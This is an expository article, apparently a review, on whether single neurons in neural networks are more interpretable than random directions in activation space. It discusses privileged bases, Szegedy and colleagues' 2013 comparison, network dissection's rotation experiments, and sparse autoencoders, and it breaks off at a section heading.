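# Are individual neurons more interpretable than random directions in activation space?

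## Units, directions and rotations of a layer

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms that a person can check. A network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, one for each of its neurons. The oldest way of explaining a network is to take one neuron at a time, find out what makes its number go up, and give it a label such as "dog faces" or "legal language". This procedure assumes that each neuron's number means something, or at least that it means more than an arbitrary combination of them would. Researchers have argued over that assumption since 2013. As a control, they apply the same procedure to a random combination of neurons and check whether it looks any less meaningful.

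### Units and directions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the sum. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's output is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer takes the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.0, so its output is zero.

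A "unit", the more neutral word for a neuron, is one coordinate of the layer's output. What counts as one coordinate depends a little on the kind of network. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images until a few years ago, a unit is a channel, meaning one filter that slides over the whole picture and produces a map of values. In a transformer, the design behind language models, the neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with the attention blocks that move information between words. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, count each number in the middle of an MLP, taken after the activation function, as a neuron.

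The layer's output on an input x is f(x), a vector of n numbers called activations. This vector is a point in an n-dimensional space, the activation space. Unit i has an axis eᵢ in that space, a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. The unit's value is the dot product ⟨f(x), eᵢ⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, which here equals the i-th number in f(x).

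The same formula works without an axis. Any vector v of length 1 is a direction, and its value on the input is

⟨f(x), v⟩ = v₁f₁(x) + v₂f₂(x) + … + vₙfₙ(x),

a weighted blend of all the units. A unit is then just the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set up the comparison in exactly this form, with eᵢ on one side and a random v on the other.

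A careless method of drawing v at random could favour the axes. The standard method, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes, is to draw n independent numbers from a normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This makes every direction equally likely. A typical weight in v is about 1/√n in size, or 1/16 in a layer of 256 units, so nearly every unit slightly affects the value of a random direction and very few affect it heavily.

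### What a rotation changes

A single random direction is a control for a single unit. To replace all n units of a layer at once, researchers use a random rotation, an n-by-n matrix Q whose rows all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The rotated layer is Qf(x), and its i-th coordinate is the dot product of f(x) with the i-th row of Q. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated a 256-unit layer of an image network. They filled a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to adjust the columns one by one until all were perpendicular. This method makes every rotation equally likely.

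A rotation loses no information, because the transposed matrix Qᵀ undoes it: QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Call the rest of the network g, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)). Now define a new upper part, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), and feed it the rotated layer:

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. If people nevertheless find fewer recognisable concepts in the coordinates of Qf(x) than in those of f(x), the reason must be the change of axes, because both vectors contain the same information.

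For example, suppose that unit a fires for dogs and unit b fires for cars. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates r₁ = (a + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − a)/√2.

| Picture | a | b | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coordinate r₁ is active for both dogs and cars, so r₁ alone is not enough to tell which is in the picture. A later layer can still recover both original units exactly, since a = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and b = (r₁ + r₂)/√2.

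The rotation mixed the concepts in this example because the layer began with one unit for dogs and another for cars. If training had instead put the two concepts on the diagonals, each unit would have responded to a mix of both, and the same 45-degree rotation would have separated them. The algebra is the same in both cases, so finding out which one real networks resemble requires experiments, such as rotating a trained layer.

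The equivalence has limited implications because the new upper part g′ begins by undoing the rotation, so g never receives rotated activations. In a network without activation functions, this would make no difference. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. If the first layer's output is rotated by O, the second layer can cancel the rotation by using W₂O⁻¹, and training could just as well have arrived at the rotated version. But when they rotated the sums inside a real image network before the activation function and retrained all the later layers, the network did not recover its accuracy.

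### Axes that the architecture singles out

Brown and colleagues' result arises because an activation function such as ReLU works on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which coordinates it gets. For example, ReLU changes the sums (1, −1) to (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (0.71, −0.71). If the rotation comes first, the sums become (0, −1.41), and ReLU then gives (0, 0).

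A layer has a privileged basis when something makes its own axes different from other possible axes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for cases where some aspect of the architecture encourages the network's features, meaning the properties of the input that it represents, to line up with the axes. The MLP neurons of a transformer have a privileged basis because of their activation function. The residual stream, the running sum of vectors that all the layers read from and add to, has no privileged basis because layers access it only through linear maps. One could therefore rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

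Elhage, Lasenby and Olah carried out that rotation on a real transformer, after changing its normalisation step so that it too did not depend on the choice of axes. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changed from its starting value of about 3.02. However, the axes of the stream were not all alike in their models. In an ordinary model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values, which should not happen if features point in random directions. They mainly suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update of each weight separately. Training can therefore make some axes special even where the architecture does not, and the term "privileged basis" now covers axes made special by either one.

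A privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes, but they may not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis a minimal condition for it to make sense to ask whether neurons are interpretable.

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, as r₁ does in the dog-and-car example. Anthropic (2023) cites the standard example, a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

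The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they overlap a little, but this does little harm as long as few of the concepts are present at the same time.

If that is right, researchers need a way to find the directions. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, on the activations of the first. It computes a list of numbers much longer than f(x), s = ReLU(W(f(x) − c) + b), in which nearly every entry is zero on any given input, and it rebuilds f(x) from the few directions whose entries are not zero. Training sets the matrix W and the vectors b and c. Learned directions are those found by fitting a method to the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, also produces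 learned directions by finding those along which the activations vary most.

### Four ways to measure "interpretable"

None of this settles what it would mean for a unit to be *more interpretable* than a direction. Researchers have measured it in four main ways:

- **Strongest examples.** An experimenter collects the inputs on which a unit or direction takes its highest values, and people judge whether those inputs have something in common, as Szegedy and colleagues did with handwritten digits and photographs.
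- **Overlap with labelled concepts.** A program compares the image regions where a unit is most active with the regions that people have labelled as, say, a lamp or a wheel, and counts a match when the overlap passes a threshold, which is the method of Bau and colleagues.
- **Explanation scores.** A person or a language model writes a description of the unit, and the score is how well that description predicts when and how strongly the unit fires.
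- **Role in the network's computation.** The researcher holds all but a small set of units at their average values and checks whether the network still does its task, then holds only that set at its averages and checks whether the ability goes away, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did for the agreement of subject and verb.

These measures can disagree about the same unit. In the dog-and-car example, the pictures that activate r₂ most strongly all show cars without dogs. A judge who saw only those pictures would conclude that r₂ detects only cars and would miss that dogs push its value below zero.

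A unit can also fail an interpretability test based on the inputs that activate it but pass one based on its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

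### Three views

On the first view, units are no more interpretable than random directions, because meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole and the axes are only a convenient place to start looking. Szegedy and colleagues concluded this in 2013, after finding that the inputs that most strongly activated random directions looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated units.

Others hold that units are more interpretable than random directions, because training aligns concepts with them. Bau and colleagues took this view after finding that a random rotation of a layer left far fewer units that matched a labelled concept. The view has recently gained support for language models too. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (each pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's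 activations) have one main job.

The third view is that learned directions are more interpretable than either units or random directions. On this view, concepts have particular directions, which a random direction will usually miss, and most of these lie off the axes, so a unit will usually miss them too. This reasoning motivated Anthropic's 2023 work and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and much of the field followed. Arora and colleagues have since challenged it, finding that on their task, sets of MLP neurons worked about as well as equally small sets of sparse-autoencoder features. The debate continues. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) answered Cammarata with measurements on 23 open models, in which larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total.

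The views differ most clearly in what they predict when someone rotates a layer and scores it again. The score should stay the same if units are nothing special, and fall if training has aligned concepts with the units. The third view is compatible with either result, since a layer's units might match a few concepts or almost none, but it does require that directions fitted to the layer score higher than the layer's own units.

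## The view that meaning lies in the whole space, not in single units

Before 2013, researchers had begun to name units after the images that activated them most. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then searched it for a neuron that could pick out faces. The best neuron correctly classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They then looked at the 48 test images that activated this neuron most, computed an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible, and concluded that the neuron had learned the concept of a face.

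Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated a unit as if it were "an object detector in its own right". They ran it on about 10 million image regions and displayed the 16 that scored highest. They did this for six of the 256 units in a convolutional layer, and described them as detectors of people, text, red blobs and so on. One unit fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) isolates a unit even more completely by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and mapping the remaining one back to pixels, to show what pattern caused it.

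Szegedy and colleagues objected that this practice assumes the units form a "distinguished basis", a set of axes especially useful for extracting meaning. Le and colleagues compared their face neuron with a baseline of 100,000 linear filters sampled at random from the training images, the best of which reached 74%. But those filters work on the image itself, so the comparison shows only that the deeper layers add something. A random mixture of neurons from the same layer as the face neuron might have done just as well.

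### The comparison

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the usual practice as a formula. Let I be a set of held-out images, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training. For unit i, the experimenter looks for

x′ = arg max ⟨f(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I,

which is the image on which the unit's value is highest, and for other images that come close to that maximum. They then replaced the axis eᵢ with a random direction v and kept the rest the same:

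x′ = arg max ⟨f(x), v⟩, over all x in I.

They tried both on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test set as I. They then tried both on AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, using the ImageNet validation set as I. For each network they showed four rows of images for units and four for random directions, and captioned each row with what its images had in common.

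| Network | Captions for units | Captions for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke; upper round stroke or lower straight stroke; left, upper round stroke; diagonal straight stroke | upper straight stroke or lower round stroke; lower left loop; round top stroke; right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | white, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

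Without the headings, it would be hard to tell which column lists units and which lists random directions. In the MNIST network, the captions for one unit and one random direction each use "or" to join two kinds of stroke. In AlexNet, two of the clearest captions, white dogs and dogs with brown heads, belong to random directions, while one unit's caption is just "postures". Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and wrote in the abstract that there is "no distinction" between high-level units and random combinations of them.

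Their short account of the experiment leaves out important details. They describe f(x) only as the "activation values of some layer", so it is unclear which layer they used and whether they took the values before or after the activation function. After a ReLU, a unit's value is never negative, but the value along a random direction can be positive or negative because about half the direction's weights are negative. They do not explain how they drew v. They call the MNIST network convolutional, but the only MNIST networks they list are fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, and a classifier built on an autoencoder.

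A bigger problem is that Szegedy and colleagues did not count how many units or directions looked coherent, ask outside raters, or compute a score. Although the abstract mentions "various methods of unit analysis", they compared units with random directions by only one method, looking at the strongest examples. They printed sixteen rows of examples in all. AlexNet has two large layers of 4,096 units each, so if they used one of those, the four rows for its units cover about one unit in a thousand. They also do not state how they chose the rows, although they note under a set of pictures later in the paper that they picked those examples strictly at random.

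Comparing four units with four random directions would not settle much, because the comparison could miss even a large difference. Suppose 90% of a layer's units look coherent but only 60% of random directions do. Four units would all look coherent with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and four random directions with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. Both sets would then look entirely coherent about one time in twelve, and much more often if someone had picked the clearest examples to show.

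In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), paid online workers looked at the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, named their common theme, and marked the images that did not fit it. The unit's precision score was the percentage of images that fit. Applying the same procedure to both units and random directions would have given a numerical comparison, where Szegedy and colleagues relied on an impression.

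The paper also lacked a control using images picked at random. A Carnegie Mellon University reading group discussed the paper in November 2014, and the presenter, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), wanted to know how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of random images. The presenter remarked that people are very good at finding meaning in random collections. In an earlier experiment, people had found themes such as motel service in random lists of words. Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) made a similar complaint about the whole field, comparing the inspection of images by eye to a Rorschach test that can reinforce a researcher's biases.

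### The argument from indistinguishability

The argument that Szegedy and colleagues built on these images has five steps:

1. If training had given units a special role in representing concepts, the strongest examples of a unit would have more in common than those of a random direction.
2. They do not have more in common.
3. So units have no special role.
4. The layer does contain information about meaning, since the images in every row share recognisable properties.
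5. So that information belongs to the activation space as a whole.

How networks compute gives the conclusion some independent support. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which is the value of f(x) along a direction, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. That direction usually mixes many units, so a concept that lies along such a mixture is as available to the next layer as a concept with its own unit. A footnote in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) raises the question of why evolution or gradient descent would be "so kind" as to make any neurons interpretable.

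Only the sixteen rows support Step 2. Step 1 is also open to doubt, because the few images that score highest along almost any direction may resemble each other. If they do, the test would miss a real difference between units and random directions.

Step 5 also has a gap. If units are no better than random directions, every direction could be about equally meaningful, or meaning could lie along a limited number of particular directions, none of which is an axis. Szegedy and colleagues claimed the first possibility when they wrote that *any* random direction has similarly interpretable properties. If they were right, there would be little point in searching for better directions, so their claim conflicts with the case for learned directions as much as with the case for units.

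### The analogy with word vectors

Szegedy and colleagues also appealed to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that relations between words become relations between vectors. Mikolov and colleagues had recently shown that directions in these spaces capture many relations and analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a gender direction, as Elhage and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

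Word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, as Szegedy and colleagues put it. The reason is that models of this kind use the vectors through dot products, and rotating two vectors u and w by the same matrix Q leaves their dot product as it was:

⟨Qu, Qw⟩ = uᵀQᵀQw = uᵀw = ⟨u, w⟩.

The training objective therefore doesn't depend on how the whole set of vectors is oriented. A rotation Q preserves the gender direction, because Qu − Qw = Q(u − w), but changes its coordinates. The seventh number in a word's vector therefore has no particular meaning, even though the space as a whole does.

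This argument is sound for word vectors, and Elhage and colleagues agree that analysing single axes there makes no sense. It applies poorly to a network like AlexNet, whose activation function gives the layers a privileged basis. The analogy shows that a space can hold meaning without special axes, but not that AlexNet's layers work this way.

The analogy also fits the "no distinction" claim less well than it first seems to. In word-vector space, the axes and random directions are equally arbitrary, and the gender direction is meaningful because someone found it by subtracting two well-chosen vectors. That is a good reason to look for particular directions, but not to expect a random one to pick out white dogs.

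### Evidence from removing units

Later researchers tested the importance of single units by removing them, and their results support the view more firmly than the images do. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured how far a network's accuracy fell when one unit was held at a fixed value, and then when larger and larger sets of units were. It tested the network's reliance on random directions by adding increasing amounts of random noise to all the units at once.

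Many of these studies concern class selectivity, or how much a unit's response varies between classes of input, such as dogs and cars. Morcos and Leavitt summarise the 2018 results as showing that networks with more selective units did no better on new data, and sometimes did worse. Another team found that removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model had little effect on how well the model detected sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that networks sometimes performed better with less of it.

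The results are mixed. One group removed several units at a time and found that selectivity was mildly beneficial, and another found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Morcos and Leavitt nevertheless concluded that researchers should pay more attention to representations spread across many neurons. They proposed a direct test: silence a direction that mixes many units and represents, say, curves, and check whether accuracy on round objects falls further than it does after silencing single curve units.

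These studies weaken the assumption that an easily labelled unit must be important to the network. But they don't settle whether individual units are more interpretable than random directions, because a unit can be easy to interpret and still be dispensable, for instance when other units do the same job.

### How the claim became the default

Szegedy and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014, and other researchers soon took up its claim. The presenter at Carnegie Mellon doubted the evidence but saw the claim as a vindication of parallel distributed processing, an older theory in which a network represents a concept as a pattern across many units. On this reading, the network has no "white flower" cell, just as the brain has no single "grandmother cell" that recognises one's grandmother. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience,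 suggested that the images for units might still be more "prototypical" than those for random directions, but the paper's comparison could not test this.

The essay *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) cites the result as having shown that looking for meaningful features need not give more meaningful pictures than looking for any features at all. It also draws a more radical conclusion from the comparison with word vectors. A point in a word-vector space can lie between all the known words and still be the best answer to an analogy. The essay calls such a point a "non-concept" because nothing in the real world corresponds to it. If hidden layers work the same way, some of what they represent may have no name.

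The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In a 2021 reading note on Szegedy and colleagues' paper, the research group Vitalab concluded that the semantic meaning of neurons' activations is "not meaningful", since random directions have similar properties. The original claim was only comparative, as Szegedy and colleagues had found recognisable themes in both their units and random directions.

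After this claim, anyone who labelled units had to show that the labels would not fit random directions equally well. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017. The number of distinct concepts that their units matched fell by about 80% under a random rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no distinction".

### Concepts off the axes

A weaker claim, which does not depend on the sixteen rows, is that people can sometimes read a concept along a direction that is not an axis. This can be true even if units are more interpretable than random directions, because a layer might have a unit for dogs and still represent wheels along a mixture of forty units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* starts from this possibility. It scores the interpretability of directions, whether they are individual neurons or come from an algorithm such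 as PCA.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) offers some evidence for the weaker claim. The researchers took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron, clustered them by the similarity of their activations, and found a separate direction, called a concept vector, for each cluster. The activations were much more similar to these concept vectors than to the neuron's own axis. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since each vector came from the cluster it was compared with, and in one example only 52 of the 100 images remained after clustering. Still, the method suits units like the one Girshick and colleagues found, which fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots. If the two kinds of image form separate clusters in activation space, each can have its own direction.

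## The view that training lines concepts up with single units

Szegedy and colleagues judged pictures by eye, which gives no score for a whole layer. Bau and colleagues wanted a score that a program could compute for every unit and every axis of a rotated layer. Their method, network dissection, counts a unit as interpretable if the image regions where it is most active overlap with something people have labelled. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the work with more networks and further rotation tests.

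### Scoring a unit against labelled images

The labels come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten images. The number of images per label varies widely, averaging 38 for scenes and 59,250 for colours.

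The program runs every image through the network and records the unit's value a at each position of its map. It then finds the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions:

P(a > T) = 0.005.

Each unit has its own threshold, so one with generally large values gains no advantage. Because the unit's map is coarser than the image, the program enlarges it by interpolation and marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. Let M(x) be the marked region of image x, and L(x) the region labelled with some concept. The unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

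IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both sums run over all images with labels of the same kind as the concept. A score of 1 would mean the two regions always coincide.

A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, the program keeps only the best match. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit, so five units that all detect cars add one to the total.

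A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low, but a unit that marked pixels at random would score much lower. Suppose a concept covers a share p of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5% of them without regard to content. The expected overlap is 0.005p, so the IoU is about

0.005p / (0.005 + 0.995p),

which never exceeds 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. The strict threshold also limits how well a good unit can do. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, all of them on the concept, its IoU is only 0.1 even though it made no false marks.

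*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that few units pass 4% even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors. The threshold explains some of this, but "detector" still overstates how well these units match their concepts. If a unit's active region and the concept's region are the same size, an overlap of just under 8% of each is enough to pass. A unit that passes as a car detector may therefore have most of its strongest activity on things other than cars.

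### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues asked paid online workers whether the program's labels made sense. Each worker saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units for an earlier study. The workers did not know which were which. The test covered only units in AlexNet that people had already found interpretable. AlexNet's five convolutional layers are called conv1 to conv5.

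| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are most reliable in conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues later rotated, but even there reliability depends on the kind of concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that workers accepted 86% of the program's scene labels in conv5 and 75% of its object labels, but only 39% of its texture labels. For the same texture units, workers accepted 96% of the phrases that people had written. The program gave one conv4 unit the texture label "chequered" where people saw windows.

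### Two hypotheses and a rotation

Bau and colleagues set out two explanations for the existence of interpretable units:

- **Hypothesis 1:** Most directions in activation space correspond to some interpretable concept. Units are interpretable only because they are directions like any other.
- **Hypothesis 2:** Interpretable directions are unusual. Units are interpretable because training converges to a special set of axes, in which individual units match meaningful factors.

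If the first hypothesis is right, rotating the layer should change which concepts its axes match but not how many. If the second is right, the number of matched concepts should fall. Bau and colleagues treated the first as the default assumption because of Szegedy and colleagues' result.

In a doctoral thesis, Bau (2021) relates the test to the dispute in neuroscience between distributed codes and the neuron doctrine, which holds that each element of perception corresponds directly to the activity of a few neurons. Defenders of distributed codes could argue that a single artificial neuron seems selective only because any combination of neurons in a dense code would seem selective too. Measuring every such combination would be hard in a brain, but a program can compute them exactly in an artificial network.

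Bau and colleagues ran the test on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The training labels named only scenes, so any unit that detected lamps or cars had learned to do so without labels for those objects. They drew a rotation uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, and used it to replace the 256 channels of conv5 with 256 fixed mixtures of them. They then dissected the rotated layer as they had the original.

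The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau's thesis gives a breakdown for what it describes as the same experiment, although its totals amount to a fall of 75%:

| Kind of concept | Original units | Random axes |
|---|---|---|
| objects | 32 | 5 |
| scenes | 6 | 1 |
| parts | 6 | 1 |
| materials | 2 | 1 |
| textures | 25 | 10 |
| colours | 1 | 0 |
| total | 72 | 18 |

Textures, the labels people trusted least, survived the rotation much better than objects did. With textures excluded, the rotation still cuts the count from 47 to 8, or by 83%, so doubtful labels are unlikely to have produced the result. The surviving matches also look weaker. Among the examples Bau displays, the best original units score 0.16 for roads and 0.14 for cars, while the best random axes score 0.09, for ball pits and dotted textures.

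This result contradicts Hypothesis 1. It also counts against the idea that meaningful directions exist but are unrelated to the axes, because rotating such a layer should not lower the count either. The count was still 18 after rotation, so Szegedy and colleagues were right that some random directions have recognisable themes, but their claim of "no distinction" does not hold for this layer.

Bau and colleagues were fairly cautious about the broader meaning of their results. They described the layer as *partially* disentangled, meaning its units separate some of the factors that make up an image. On their project page, they called the interpretable units found so far "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

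### Turning the axes gradually

They also rotated the layer part of the way. A rotation of 256-dimensional space consists of separate turns in 128 planes, each through its own angle θ. The partial rotation Q^α turns each plane through αθ, where α ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). A standard matrix method, the Schur decomposition, finds the planes.

It is possible to work out how far each axis moves. In a large random rotation, the angles are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. The weight that a new axis keeps on its original unit is therefore close to the average of cos(αθ) over that range, which is

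sin(πα) / (πα).

Bau and colleagues increased α in steps of 0.2. By this formula, the new axes are about 21, 41, 60 and 76 degrees from the original ones at the first four steps, and nearly perpendicular to them at the last. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. Under Hypothesis 1 it should have stayed level, because an axis 41 degrees from a unit would match concepts as well as the unit itself. The gradual fall suggests that an axis matches concepts less well as it moves away from the unit.

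### Repeating the rotation and retraining the network

The result from one random rotation of one network could have been a fluke, so Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied complete rotations ten times to each of two other AlexNets. One had learned to classify scenes from Places365, a related collection with 365 categories, and the other objects from ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped in both networks. The drop was larger in the Places365 network, which they attribute to it having more detectors at the start. The ImageNet result is especially relevant to the earlier dispute because Szegedy and colleagues had also used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

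A rotated layer contains the same information as the original, but later layers might still be harder to train on it. To test this, Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the Places365 network up to the pooling step after conv5. They then gave the three remaining layers new random weights and retrained them, once on the original activations and once on randomly rotated ones. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

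The small gap makes sense because the rotation came directly before a layer of weights, which can learn to cancel it. Brown and colleagues instead rotated the sums before an activation function, and their network did not recover. Zhou, Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can be equally accurate with much less interpretable axes, so researchers have to measure interpretability separately from accuracy.

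That does not explain why training aligned the units with concepts. The layers below the rotation had already been trained, so the experiment could not test whether alignment had made their training easier.

### A direction that only looks like a head detector

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also looked for cases where a rotated axis might do as well as a unit, by comparing the best unit with the best rotated axis for each of five concepts. For most of the concepts, the unit had both a higher IoU and more convincing pictures.

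Heads were an exception. The images that most strongly activated the best rotated axis looked highly consistent, and someone shown only those images would probably have called it a head detector. But across all of Broden, the axis overlapped less with labelled heads than the unit did.

The two tests differ greatly in how much of a direction's behaviour they cover. Broden has more than 60,000 images, and a conv5 channel has 13 × 13 = 169 positions per image, or about 10 million positions in total. The top 0.5% is about 50,000 positions, whereas a person looking at the strongest examples sees only a handful. A random direction can be consistent across that handful and much less consistent across the thousands of others. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between their two sets of pictures.

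### How training changes the alignment

AlexNet's activation function works on each unit separately, so it singles out the unit axes even before training. The rotation test alone cannot separate the activation function's effect from the effect of training, so *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the dissection on a network with one kind of activation function removed. But Bau, Zhou and their colleagues found that training affects how many concepts the units match, and which ones.

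Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. By then the network had processed about 2.6 million images, at 256 per step, which is slightly more than one pass through Places205. Two units that first detected roads later switched to detecting cars and airplanes. Bau and colleagues also trained three more copies of the network from different random starting weights. All of them reached similar numbers of detectors, so the original result did not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

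The training task also affects which concepts units detect. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained to classify images with AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. The second group developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. They suggest that units come to represent the concepts the task requires.

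Increasing the number of conv5 units in a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 also gave many more concepts a matching unit, although accuracy hardly changed. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 added few concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more factors, or that the task may not reward it for doing so.

Batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping each unit's values in a standard range. Adding it to every convolutional layer raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues guess that it "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. The effect might then resemble that of a random rotation.

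They present this as an intuition, and it fits only loosely. Batch normalisation replaces each unit's value aᵢ with

(aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the unit's average and σᵢ its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Whitening in the strict sense does more. As Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out, it also removes the correlations between units. The covariance matrix, which records all the variances and correlations, then becomes the identity matrix I. Since QIQᵀ = I for every rotation Q, these statistics look the same along any set of axes. Batch normalisation leaves the correlations in place, so a rotation would usually still change the statistics.

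ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout, yet it had more unique detectors than any other network in the comparison. But its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, against 256 in AlexNet, which gives it far more chances to match a concept. Another network, VGG, had the most unique detectors per unit. The comparison between networks therefore neither confirms nor refutes the guess about batch normalisation.

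Chen and colleagues used whitening for the opposite purpose, in a module that aligns a layer's axes with concepts chosen in advance. They found that the module did not reduce accuracy. Networks can therefore be equally accurate whether their axes match concepts by design, through ordinary training, or hardly at all.

### Missing concepts and chosen thresholds

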